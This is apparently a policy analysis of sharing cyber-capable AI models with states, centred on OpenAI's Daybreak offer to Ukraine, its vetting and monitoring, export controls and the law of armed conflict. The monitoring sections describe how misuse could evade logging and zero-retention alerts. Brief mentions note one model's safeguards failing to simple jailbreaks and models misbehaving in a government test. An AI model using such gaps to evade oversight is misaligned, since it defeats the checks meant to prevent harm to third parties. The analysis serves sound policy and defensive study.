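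Suppose that attackers get a comparable model six months after a developer first shares its own. Software makers get access on the first day and need six months to fix the flaws in their programs. A ministry needs four months to fix the code that only it runs. Both work at a steady pace. The last two columns give the share of flaws they have fixed when the attackers catch up:

| Policy | Attackers catch up after | Software makers | Ministry |
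|---|---|---|---|
| Small circle: the ministry joins after 5 months | 6 months | 100% | 25% |
| Wide circle: the ministry joins after 1 month, and nothing leaks | 6 months | 100% | 100% |
| Wide circle, with leaks that cost 2 months | 4 months | 67% | 75% |
| Wide circle, with leaks that cost 4 months | 2 months | 33% | 25% |

If giving more recipients access doesn't shorten the lead, the small group has no advantage in this example. If it shortens the lead by four months, the ministry gains nothing and the software makers lose a great deal. Between these extremes, the ministry gains while the software makers lose, and the ministry shares their loss because its computers also run their programs.

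The choice therefore depends mainly on how much admitting more recipients would shorten the lead, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that the loss would be small. Z.ai caught up, or nearly did, while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and the one known leak came through a supplier. Suppose that a leak would shorten the lead by four months, and that adding vetted states made such a leak 5 percentage points more likely. The average loss would be 0.2 months, or about six days, while the ministry in the example would start four months earlier. The estimate could be far too low if a recipient were careless or dishonest, so this is an argument for admitting states that a developer has good reason to trust.

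It also assumes that the ministry can fix the flaws it finds within four months. If the ministry had old software and needed a year, joining after one month would let it fix 42% of its flaws in time, compared with 8% if it joined after five months. Early access would still help, but most of the flaws would remain.

Published fixes for shared software also give attackers clues about the flaws, and an open-weight model can now use those fixes to build working exploits before users have the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each. The fastest took 12 hours, while Firefox ships updates once a week. The researchers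 spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including the cost of building the test environment. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

If more defenders get early access, they will publish more fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. If attackers catch up before a ministry has patched its systems, the ministry will have to rely partly on defences that work on unpatched systems, such as the off-site backups and malware detection that Ukraine received in 2022.

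## How suppliers vet a state and check its use of AI access

A developer that wants to admit only trustworthy states has to identify them and notice if it misjudged one. OpenAI's offer to Ukraine is a good case for studying how far a supplier can do this, because OpenAI publishes many of its rules for Daybreak, the programme Ukraine would join.

### The offer of 23 September

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would offer Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure against cyberattacks. OpenAI's partner is the Ministry of Digital Transformation, and Ukrainian teams are to get tools to find vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, announced the offer in New York with Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco. CERT-UA handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including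 attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecoms.

*'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that the access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models.

*OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) lists the planned uses that Kushneruk described at the announcement: incident response, sorting threats by urgency, log analysis, keeping an inventory of systems, code analysis and validating vulnerabilities. After an attack, people have to search thousands of log entries for the few that matter, and Kushneruk wants AI to help them do this faster without replacing them. Most of the planned uses concern Ukraine's own machines and resemble the malware detection that Microsoft supplied in 2022. Only code analysis and vulnerability validation are likely to turn up a flaw that someone could use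 against another country.

Johnson also writes that OpenAI is pledging over $1 billion in subsidised tokens to support the initiative, which reads as if the whole sum were for Ukraine. The $1 billion is a global commitment that OpenAI had announced on 3 September. OpenAI wanted recipients, starting with American ones, to use it within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that it is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks, so Ukraine may well draw on it, but nobody has published Ukraine's share. By comparison, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help, after attacks on American water systems.

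OpenAI has not said publicly which Ukrainian agencies may use the tools, how many people may use them, which Daybreak tiers they are in, how long the free access will last or what records the company will keep. Zorz counts the digital ministry among OpenAI's government users, but no later news report appears to describe a Ukrainian team using the tools.

Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the BBC when commenting on the offer that big technology companies had long supported Ukraine, partly out of altruism and partly for the data and intelligence they get from it, according to InternetUA's summary. Monitoring could serve both purposes, because a company that watches Ukrainian defenders use its model also learns how Russia attacks them.

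### Who is asking

In April 2026 OpenAI began to rely less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). That month, a source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI has since given governments their own application form, so the process may now differ.

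OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the process for companies. The applicant fills in a form. Persona, an identity-checking firm, then emails the applicant's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability. If OpenAI approves the organisation, it confirms which tier, models and accounts the approval covers.

Nobody doubts that Ukraine's digital ministry exists, so a check designed to expose fake companies reveals little about it, but the check does help against impostors. A Russian intelligence officer would have good reason to apply in the ministry's name, and OpenAI can catch this by confirming the application with people it already knows in Kyiv.

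Stolen logins have become a bigger worry since outsiders reached Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's login. Since September OpenAI has required people with individual Daybreak accounts to use a hardware security key, a small device that a thief can't copy over the internet. Organisations in the higher tier must make their staff sign in through one central system. By default, those that connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber must also name the internet addresses their requests will come from. With these measures OpenAI can tell that a request came from the ministry's account and, for some models, from its network, but not whom the user was acting for.

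### Who gets approval

OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, according to its description of Trusted Access. It may ask about the organisation's existing skills and planned work. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI doesn't exclude applicants for being military. Defence and law enforcement organisations were among those with access in early September. The limit to civilian infrastructure is therefore specific to the Ukrainian offer, and OpenAI has to enforce it without a general ban on military customers.

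After approval, much of the control passes to the customer. OpenAI leaves Daybreak switched off until the customer's administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. Suppose the digital ministry's administrator gives an account to an officer on loan from military intelligence. To OpenAI, the officer would look like any other ministry user. It could ask for the officer's name and employer, but it might not be able to check the answer, because governments don't usually publish lists of their intelligence staff.

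A supplier may be able to identify the officer sooner from the work than from the account. Someone who spends the week on hospital logs looks like a civilian defender, while someone who keeps asking about a Russian refinery's control system does not. But a civilian defender and an officer could both do many of the same tasks. For example, Ukraine's railway, which kept its trains running when Russian hackers attacked it in 2025, carries soldiers as well as civilians. Repairing its booking system helps both, and it would be unreasonable for OpenAI to object.

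### Blue and Red

OpenAI uses filters outside its general models to screen users' cyber requests, and it trains the models themselves to refuse some tasks. Blue removes the filters on certain models for approved defensive work. Red adds specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting round a login:

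| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Red users can also use GPT-5.6 Sol, so the BBC's report doesn't show which tier Ukraine would be in. Blue seems more likely, since the report names no specialised model and OpenAI lists its government application form under Blue. If Ukraine is in Blue, the model would refuse about 49 of every 50 requests of this kind.

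This safeguard applies mainly to writing exploits, where it looks strong. In another of OpenAI's internal tests, which rewarded finding serious flaws, demonstrating them and reporting them well, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter reports. A state with Blue can therefore search for flaws with a very capable model. If the state wanted an exploit that the model refused to write, it could hand the flaw to its own specialists or to GLM-5.3, whose safeguards fail against simple techniques.

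Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards for them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and relaxes those only for Red users. A cautious developer can thus give a state access while withholding the latest abilities. Honest defenders then have to choose between the newest model and one that refuses less.

### Which systems a state may examine

Daybreak users may work on systems, applications, networks or data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. The word "operate" arguably covers Linux and other shared software that they run. Any rule that limits a state to its own systems has this weakness.

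How well could OpenAI tell the ministry's own code from someone else's? The answer depends on what the ministry's staff submit:

- Public source code is the easy case. OpenAI could compare it with published projects and see that it belongs to Linux or Firefox, though this would prove nothing improper.
- A finished commercial program usually contains its maker's name and version number. The ministry may well have a licence to run it, in which case the rule arguably allows the work.
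- An internet address often leads to its registered owner, so a scan of a Moscow bank should stand out. An intruder could disguise the target by sending the work through a rented server.
- Private source code is the hardest. If nobody has published it, the ministry's land registry and a program stolen from a Russian factory may look equally unfamiliar.

OpenAI could ask the ministry to register its code and networks in advance, then look for any use of the access on code or networks that aren't listed. This would catch careless breaches and some deliberate ones. It would not catch misuse involving shared software, because even an honest list would include that software.

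The standard rules also don't suit the Ukrainian offer well. Customers may not pass Daybreak on to outside users, and the digital ministry doesn't own most of the power stations and hospitals it would like to protect. The ministry's staff could examine a hospital's network with the hospital's permission, but they couldn't share their logins with the hospital's technicians. OpenAI could approve each operator separately or agree special terms with Kyiv. Separate approval would show OpenAI more clearly who is doing the work, but it would mean a lot of paperwork for people who are under attack.

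### What monitoring can pick up

A single request rarely reveals a user's intent. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule is based on the same reasoning, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and bad for business, and has since softened it for some customers.

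OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their requests and answers after processing them. It has developed Private Safety Processing, which still lets automated systems detect patterns across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer's data stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate.

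Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, so a ministry would have to ask for it. It would have good reason to, because its requests would describe unfixed security holes in Ukraine's power grid, and a foreign company's records of those would be valuable to Russian hackers. But under zero retention, the customer gets the full alert about any misuse, while OpenAI gets only a category and a severity rating. This arrangement depends on the customer wanting to know about misuse, as a bank would if it had a rogue employee. If a minister had ordered the misuse, the full alert would go to the ministry that was committing it.

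False alarms make this worse, because Houze's suspicious pattern also matches CERT-UA's routine work. An investigator looks for the weakness that let a hacker in, then asks how the hacker kept remote access and which security tools could have detected it. Suppose, for illustration, that Ukrainian teams hold 10,000 conversations with the model, that 10 of them involve misuse, and that the monitoring flags 90% of those 10 and 1% of the rest. OpenAI would get 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be real. Its staff could sort these out in a few days if they had the records, but would otherwise have to ask Kyiv.

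Monitoring is also meant to catch the model itself misbehaving, as models did in AISI's July test. The ministry and OpenAI share an interest in this. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex, its coding tool, to turn on automatic review of risky actions before the agent carries them out, and advises them to keep agents away from production systems and the open internet. A ministry that follows this advice is much less likely to attack a third party by accident, but it has to build the sealed test environment itself.

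An alert can lead to suspension, which the customer can appeal by sharing the relevant records. A mistaken suspension could come at a terrible time for a state under attack, so OpenAI would probably want to speak to the ministry first, but that would also warn a dishonest ministry. Honest or not, the ministry would keep what it had already found. Access may not return quickly, and OpenAI warns Daybreak users who lose it that reapplying doesn't guarantee they will get it back.

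### How Microsoft learned of misuse in its cloud

Checking use is easier for a company that filters a ministry's traffic, because the company runs the defence itself and the ministry makes hardly any separate use of the service. A cloud provider may know very little about what its customers do, as an Israeli military unit's use of Microsoft's cloud shows.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli defense unit was storing recordings of phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The newspaper had investigated with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Sources said the recordings came from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review on 15 August, hired an outside law firm and said its standard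 terms prohibited such use.

On 25 September, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, as its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers never opened the ministry's content, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They reviewed Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access.

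Microsoft prohibited the conduct and had the recordings on its own machines, but it still needed journalists to tell it where to look. Once they did, billing and storage records were enough for it to act within 50 days of the article. An AI developer that offers zero retention would be in much the same position, though with somewhat better clues.

Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian text republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's questions. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, which shows that a supplier can end one service to a state without ending protective ones. This would be harder for an AI developer if a single model provided both kinds of service, although the developer could move the state from Red to Blue.

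### When an approved state body wants to attack

Daybreak's terms cover defensive use. Users must accept a policy that forbids compromising computer systems with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. A Ukrainian military hacker ordered to break into a Russian army network might argue that his orders count as authorisation. The rule on permitted targets makes this argument weak, because the network's owner hasn't agreed, but OpenAI should specify whose permission counts.

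The US military has a different contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026) says the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety protocols, but not for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud and runs its own safety systems there, which it says lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. But breaking into a foreign army's computers can be lawful, so unless another term forbids it, OpenAI could observe a whole operation of this kind and find no breach of contract.

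In March OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. Poulson, an independent journalist, reports that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command at the time. The contract doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But the same general heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, so excluding only the NSA may have little practical effect.

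Cyber Command is open about wanting AI for attack as well as defence. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is piloting commercial models and building systems that let its operators switch between them. A supplier that objected to an operation might lose the customer without stopping the operation, because operators could switch to another model.

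In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA had Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Most other recipients were scanning their own systems with the model, but it was unclear what the NSA was doing with it. The Financial Times later reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use, and the agency could use it to break into Chinese or Iranian networks. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. These accounts come from major news reporting on a secret agency, so they are stronger evidence than a rumour but weaker than a published contract.

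If the report is right, a model that Semafor describes as going to selected institutions for defence also went to one of them for attack, with Anthropic's help. Anthropic's engineers may then have had a better view of the customer's work than any log could give. The offensive use would have gone ahead because Anthropic accepted it, not because it lacked oversight.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Ukraine lacks the leverage to punish a supplier like that, so OpenAI can hold it to tighter terms than the American military would accept. An American agency can still lose access, but perhaps because its own government limits it. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported such a case in June.

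Nobody can judge from the word "access" whether a state may use a model to attack. OpenAI offered Ukraine, which is at war, help with civilian defence only, but allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. A developer that wants other governments to believe its limits on offensive use would have to publish the terms for each state.

### Better records, but only up to the answer

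There is a good case that AI access gives a supplier more oversight than the wartime services did. The four arrangements below differ mostly in how much the customer does out of the supplier's sight:

| Supplier | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering provider | The traffic it filters and what it blocks | Very little that could do harm |
| Cloud provider that doesn't open customers' content | Storage, computing and services used | What the data are and what the customer's programs do |
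| AI developer that keeps records | Requests and answers, while it keeps them | What the customer does with an answer |
| AI developer with zero retention | The type and severity of alerts | Requests, answers and what the customer does with them |

An AI developer that keeps records can read what users ask for, whereas SpaceX couldn't tell from a dish's location what a soldier was using it for. If a ministry's employee asks for a way into a particular Russian hospital's network, the developer has a written record of the target and something close to the intention. Staff who know their requests are recorded will be more careful, and a state that values its access has a reason to discipline them.

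The most dangerous requests don't have to look like that. Suppose a Ukrainian team asks a model to examine an open-source mail server the ministry runs. The model finds a serious flaw, suggests a patch and writes a clear report. Everything in the record is proper. The team then installs the patch on its own server, and a colleague takes a printout of the report to a military unit, which uses the flaw to attack a Russian ministry. No amount of logging would have caught this, because the team was following good practice until the printout left the building.

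A developer could narrow the gap by following up on flaws in shared software. It would record each flaw a ministry found and later ask for proof that the software's maintainers had received a report, which the maintainers could confirm. If the ministry found 60 such flaws in a month and could show reports for 52, the developer would ask about the other eight. With 30-day retention, the developer would have to list the flaws promptly, and with zero retention it would need the ministry's help to list them. A ministry might still report a flaw to the maintainers and pass it to its army the same day, and the army could then use it until a patch arrived.

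It would be safer for someone other than the state to search for flaws, as Microsoft did when it mapped unpatched devices in Ukraine and gave Kyiv the results. OpenAI already has partners that run security services with its models. Such a partner could examine the land registry, send the ministry patches for it, and report any flaw in shared software directly to the maintainers. The ministry would learn about its own code and much less about everyone else's. Kyiv would have to show its code to another foreign company, and might reasonably prefer to train its own people. But when a developer only partly trusts a state, this arrangement would get most of the repairs done while giving the state little information it could use to attack others.

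## How law treats protecting a state and supplying it with cyber capability

When an American security firm examines Ukraine's land registry and sends the digital ministry a report on its flaws, it normally needs no export licence. If the firm sent a Ukrainian army unit a similar report on a Russian military network, export law might require a licence, and the employee who wrote the report might lose the protection from attack that the law of armed conflict gives civilians. In 2026, though, the US government's wishes shaped foreign access to AI models at least as much as any written rule.

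### Controls on intrusion software

Forty-two states, including Russia and Ukraine, belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which they agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. The lists take effect through each member's own law. In the EU, one regulation makes them directly applicable in every member state, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026).

In 2013 the members added controls related to intrusion software. This is, roughly, code that evades or defeats a device's defences in order to take its data or make it run someone else's instructions. Most exploits fit that description, but the controls cover the things around an exploit:

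- systems and software specially designed to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software
- unpublished know-how for developing it

The *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most American export controls, explains that the exploit itself isn't on the list. A company may therefore need a licence to export a platform that launches exploits, or the know-how behind one, but usually not to export the exploit. Stricter American rules on arms exports may cover exploits for military attack. This odd result partly reflects what governments were worried about. SIPRI's *Export controls and spyware* (2025) notes that controls in this area have focused on surveillance tools, not offensive malware.

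The United States first tried to apply the 2013 list in a 2015 proposal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the proposal drew almost 300 comments, many warning that it would burden or even cripple legitimate security research. Under it, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German product might have needed a licence to explain the flaw to the maker. The United States renegotiated the list with the other members, and in December 2017 they narrowed the controls on tools and exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The United States issued its own rule in October 2021.

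Both exemptions depend on who receives the information. In the definition that the law firm HSF Kramer (2021) quotes, vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, so that they can resolve it. Incident response means giving such people the information they need about an attack. A report on a mail server flaw therefore qualifies if it goes to the server's maintainers, but not if it goes to a military unit that wants to break into mail servers.

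An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets American companies send items that remain on the list to most countries without a licence. It generally excludes the governments of countries that Washington lists over security, weapons proliferation or arms embargo concerns. The Commerce Department took Ukraine off those country lists in December 2020, so companies can use the exception to supply Ukrainian ministries. Israel and Taiwan are American partners but are on the lists, so the exception normally doesn't cover their ministries. It does cover their national incident response teams when they are responding to an attack or disclosing a flaw.

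eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* also contains a restriction that matters more for a state at war. The exception is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without the system owner's permission. The text makes no allowance for a country defending itself against an invader. A firm that knew Ukrainian forces would use its exploit platform against a Russian network would have to find another exception or apply for a licence.

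Most protective services fall well outside these rules. A traffic filter doesn't deliver intrusion software to anyone, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says a related control on mass surveillance equipment doesn't cover firewalls or products that detect attacks.

### Weights, hosted access and lists of flaws

In January 2025 the Biden administration added a control on model weights. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a blog post about the dispute over Mythos, summarises it. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that officials estimated fewer than five models in the world exceeded. The United States would normally have refused a licence to send these models' weights outside a group of 18 allies, which did not include Ukraine or Poland. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect,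 and no general control on weights appears to have replaced it.

Export law is harder to apply to hosted access. The Commerce Department usually doesn't treat a foreign customer's use of software over the internet as an export of that software if the customer doesn't get a copy. The model's answers may still count as exports, since they can contain controlled know-how. The June 2026 directive barred foreigners from hosted models regardless of this distinction.

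American export rules therefore treat the things a state might receive quite differently:

| What the state receives | Usual treatment under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Hosted access | No export of the model itself, unless the government orders otherwise; some answers may count as exports |
| Model weights | An export, but with no special control since May 2025; embargoes and limits on harmful uses still apply |
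| A list of flaws, for the people who will fix them | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
| A detailed list of flaws, for an attack | Possibly controlled know-how, and the main exception is unavailable |
| A working exploit | Not on the intrusion software list, but possibly an arms export if it is for military use |

Legal restrictions don't match the danger very closely. Model weights would give a state the most capability, and permanently, but the only special control on them lasted a few months. The June directive stopped hosted access, even though a developer can still monitor and withdraw it.

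The 2013 negotiators didn't have to consider whether the list covers specialised cyber models. The list covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. A general model that can also write exploits probably falls outside that phrase. GPT-5.6-Cyber is harder to classify, because OpenAI trained it to refuse fewer requests for work such as building exploit chains. OpenAI could argue that it designed the model for defenders. The question hardly arises while the model stays on OpenAI's servers, but it would arise immediately if a state asked for the weights.

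An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let US agencies test their most capable models for 30 days before release, but this testing is voluntary. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios reported that the order explicitly avoids a licensing regime. Ten days after signing the order, the administration stopped two models with a letter, so a developer that follows every published rule can still be unsure whether it may serve a foreign ministry next month.

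### When help counts as taking part in the fighting

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1977 treaty that protects civilians from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaty doesn't define a direct part. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed three tests in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The guidance isn't binding, but most lawyers start from it. An act has to meet all three tests:

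1. **Harm.** The act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The act is likely to cause that harm in a single step, or it is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. **Link to the conflict.** The act is designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. What counts is the purpose of the act itself, not the person's private motives.

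Applied to help with cyber defence and attack, they give roughly these results:

| Act | Harm | Direct causation | Link to the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a hospital's traffic | No | No | No |
| Finding flaws in a hospital's software and telling the hospital | No | No | No |
| Supplying a flaw for a planned attack on a Russian air defence network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving the Ukrainian army a flaw in common software, with no known target | Probably | Disputed | Yes, if the purpose of the handover is to help the army fight Russia |

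Filtering a hospital's traffic may frustrate Russian hackers, but that isn't the kind of harm the first test covers, because the law forbids attacks on hospitals. Finding software flaws for the hospital is just as safe legally. If the Russian army runs the same software, someone may one day exploit the flaw there, but a report to the hospital is neither designed to cause that harm nor part of the attack.

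A filter for the defence ministry is harder to classify. The Red Cross treats guarding a military target against the enemy as direct participation. It mainly had armed guards in mind, and lawyers haven't settled how far this view applies to an engineer who keeps an army's network running under attack. Companies have already done work whose legal status is unclear in this way. In 2022, Microsoft warned Ukrainian military institutions of Russian intrusions.

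Lawyers disagree most about the last row of the table. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, treats finding vulnerabilities in a chosen target as direct participation, but not publishing malware for anyone to use. The experts disagreed about a supplier who doesn't know the target but gives malware to people who will clearly use it to attack. Lawyers have the same disagreement about bombs. The Red Cross considers assembling a homemade bomb in a workshop normally too remote from the explosion to count, but Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who directed the manual, argued that it should count. An engineer who writes exploits for an army is in about the same legal position as the bomb-maker.

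With a hosted model, the soldier who asks for the flaw may be the only person who knows what it is for. A developer's employee who keeps the servers running is like a technician who maintains equipment, and the manual's experts did not consider such maintenance direct participation. An engineer who works alongside a military customer and adapts the model for that night's target has a much weaker claim to civilian protection. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA with cyber operations, and the three tests would apply to that work if it supported an attack in an armed conflict.

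An employee who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack only while doing so, and colleagues keep theirs. But the employee remains a civilian, so Russia could prosecute them if captured for acts that a soldier may lawfully commit. A lawful attack on someone in San Francisco is unlikely, since a Russian strike there would be an attack on the United States, which this rule doesn't justify. The rule matters more for staff who work in or travel to Ukraine.

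A different rule applies to data centres. An enemy may attack one if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, even if everyone inside is a civilian. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians, which would be heavy if the same machines served hospitals. Cloud hosting already carried this risk in 2022, when Microsoft's data centres supported Ukraine's military operations as well as its civil ones. An AI developer can reduce the risk by running military work in separate places, and by limiting a civilian offer to civilian use, as OpenAI says it is doing with Ukraine. These legal limits and precautions give little protection against an attacker who ignores the law.

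### The room companies had in 2022

Microsoft acted against Foxblade without waiting for permission. It alerted the White House, but Pell describes this as cooperation and mentions no request for approval. Its president, Brad Smith, stressed that Microsoft was "a company and not a government or a country" and could succeed only in close coordination with governments, a position that was easy to accept when Washington wanted the same thing.

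Anthropic had less freedom to expand access in 2026. At the end of April, an unnamed official said that the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that had Mythos Preview. The official cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Part of the worry was that new users would slow the model down for federal agencies. Anthropic replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional recipients with the government. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* points out that the objection had no basis in statute. The objection can't have been final, because Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

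### How the EU got access to Mythos

The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, waited until September. Press accounts of the months before conflict in places.

In late May, European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos AI model. *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in the Miami Herald, cites a person familiar with the plans who said that a final decision would probably need US approval. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic treated clearance from Washington as a condition for giving foreign governments access.

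Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But a source told Agence Europe that the two sides had not yet agreed on terms for secure access.

After the order of 12 June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA had been cut off, while some early American partners, such as Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. But MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". The Commission was in a position to know, so ENISA most likely lost the prospect of access in June rather than a working account. Reports that counted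 it among Glasswing's users that month were premature.

The Commission objected that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes EU officials taking their case to the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one.

The US government lifted the order on 30 June. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

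About 102 days passed between Anthropic's offer and that confirmation, but the order was in force for only 18 of them, so it can't explain the whole wait. Agreeing on terms took some of that time. American influence also continued after the order ended, as Anthropic was still coordinating with the government in July on when foreign partners could have Mythos 5. Public sources don't show how much each of these three factors added to the wait.

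OpenAI's choices show that the developer still mattered. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model in May, while Anthropic's talks dragged on. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that by September OpenAI had given ENISA both GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. The two companies reached different results under the same government. This doesn't prove that Anthropic could have moved faster, because the companies' models and their relations with the White House also differed.

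The evidence that the US government can stop access is firm, and Anthropic's own statement shows that it consulted the government about new recipients. The claim that every foreign government needed clearance rests on unnamed sources. Even so, Anthropic appears to have sought approval before sharing what it had built, a large change from 2022, when Microsoft told the White House about its findings.

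### Who should decide

People who want governments to decide compare cyber capability to weapons. If a state uses an American model to break into a third country's power grid, the victim will blame the US government as well as the developer. A government also has intelligence about the recipient that no company can match, and voters can remove it from office. American law may already treat sending a military exploit abroad as an arms export, so it would be strange to let a company decide alone which armies get a model that can write such exploits.

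The US government's own interests weaken this position. It was worried about slower service for federal agencies when it opposed Anthropic's expansion, and the NSA would lose some ways into foreign networks if allies patched their software. Chatham House criticises US policy as volatile and argues that shutting out allied governments and testing institutes leaves everyone less prepared for a shared crisis. The comparison with weapons is also incomplete. ENISA wanted Mythos for defence, and some AI models, unlike fighter jets, are available to anyone, including GLM-5.3, which can now be downloaded from a Chinese company.

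Companies have a good claim to discretion where speed and technical knowledge count. Microsoft released a signature for Foxblade in under three hours, which no licensing office could have matched. A developer knows best what its model can do and may be able to see how a recipient uses it. If several developers decide separately, a state that one turns down can try another, as the EU did.

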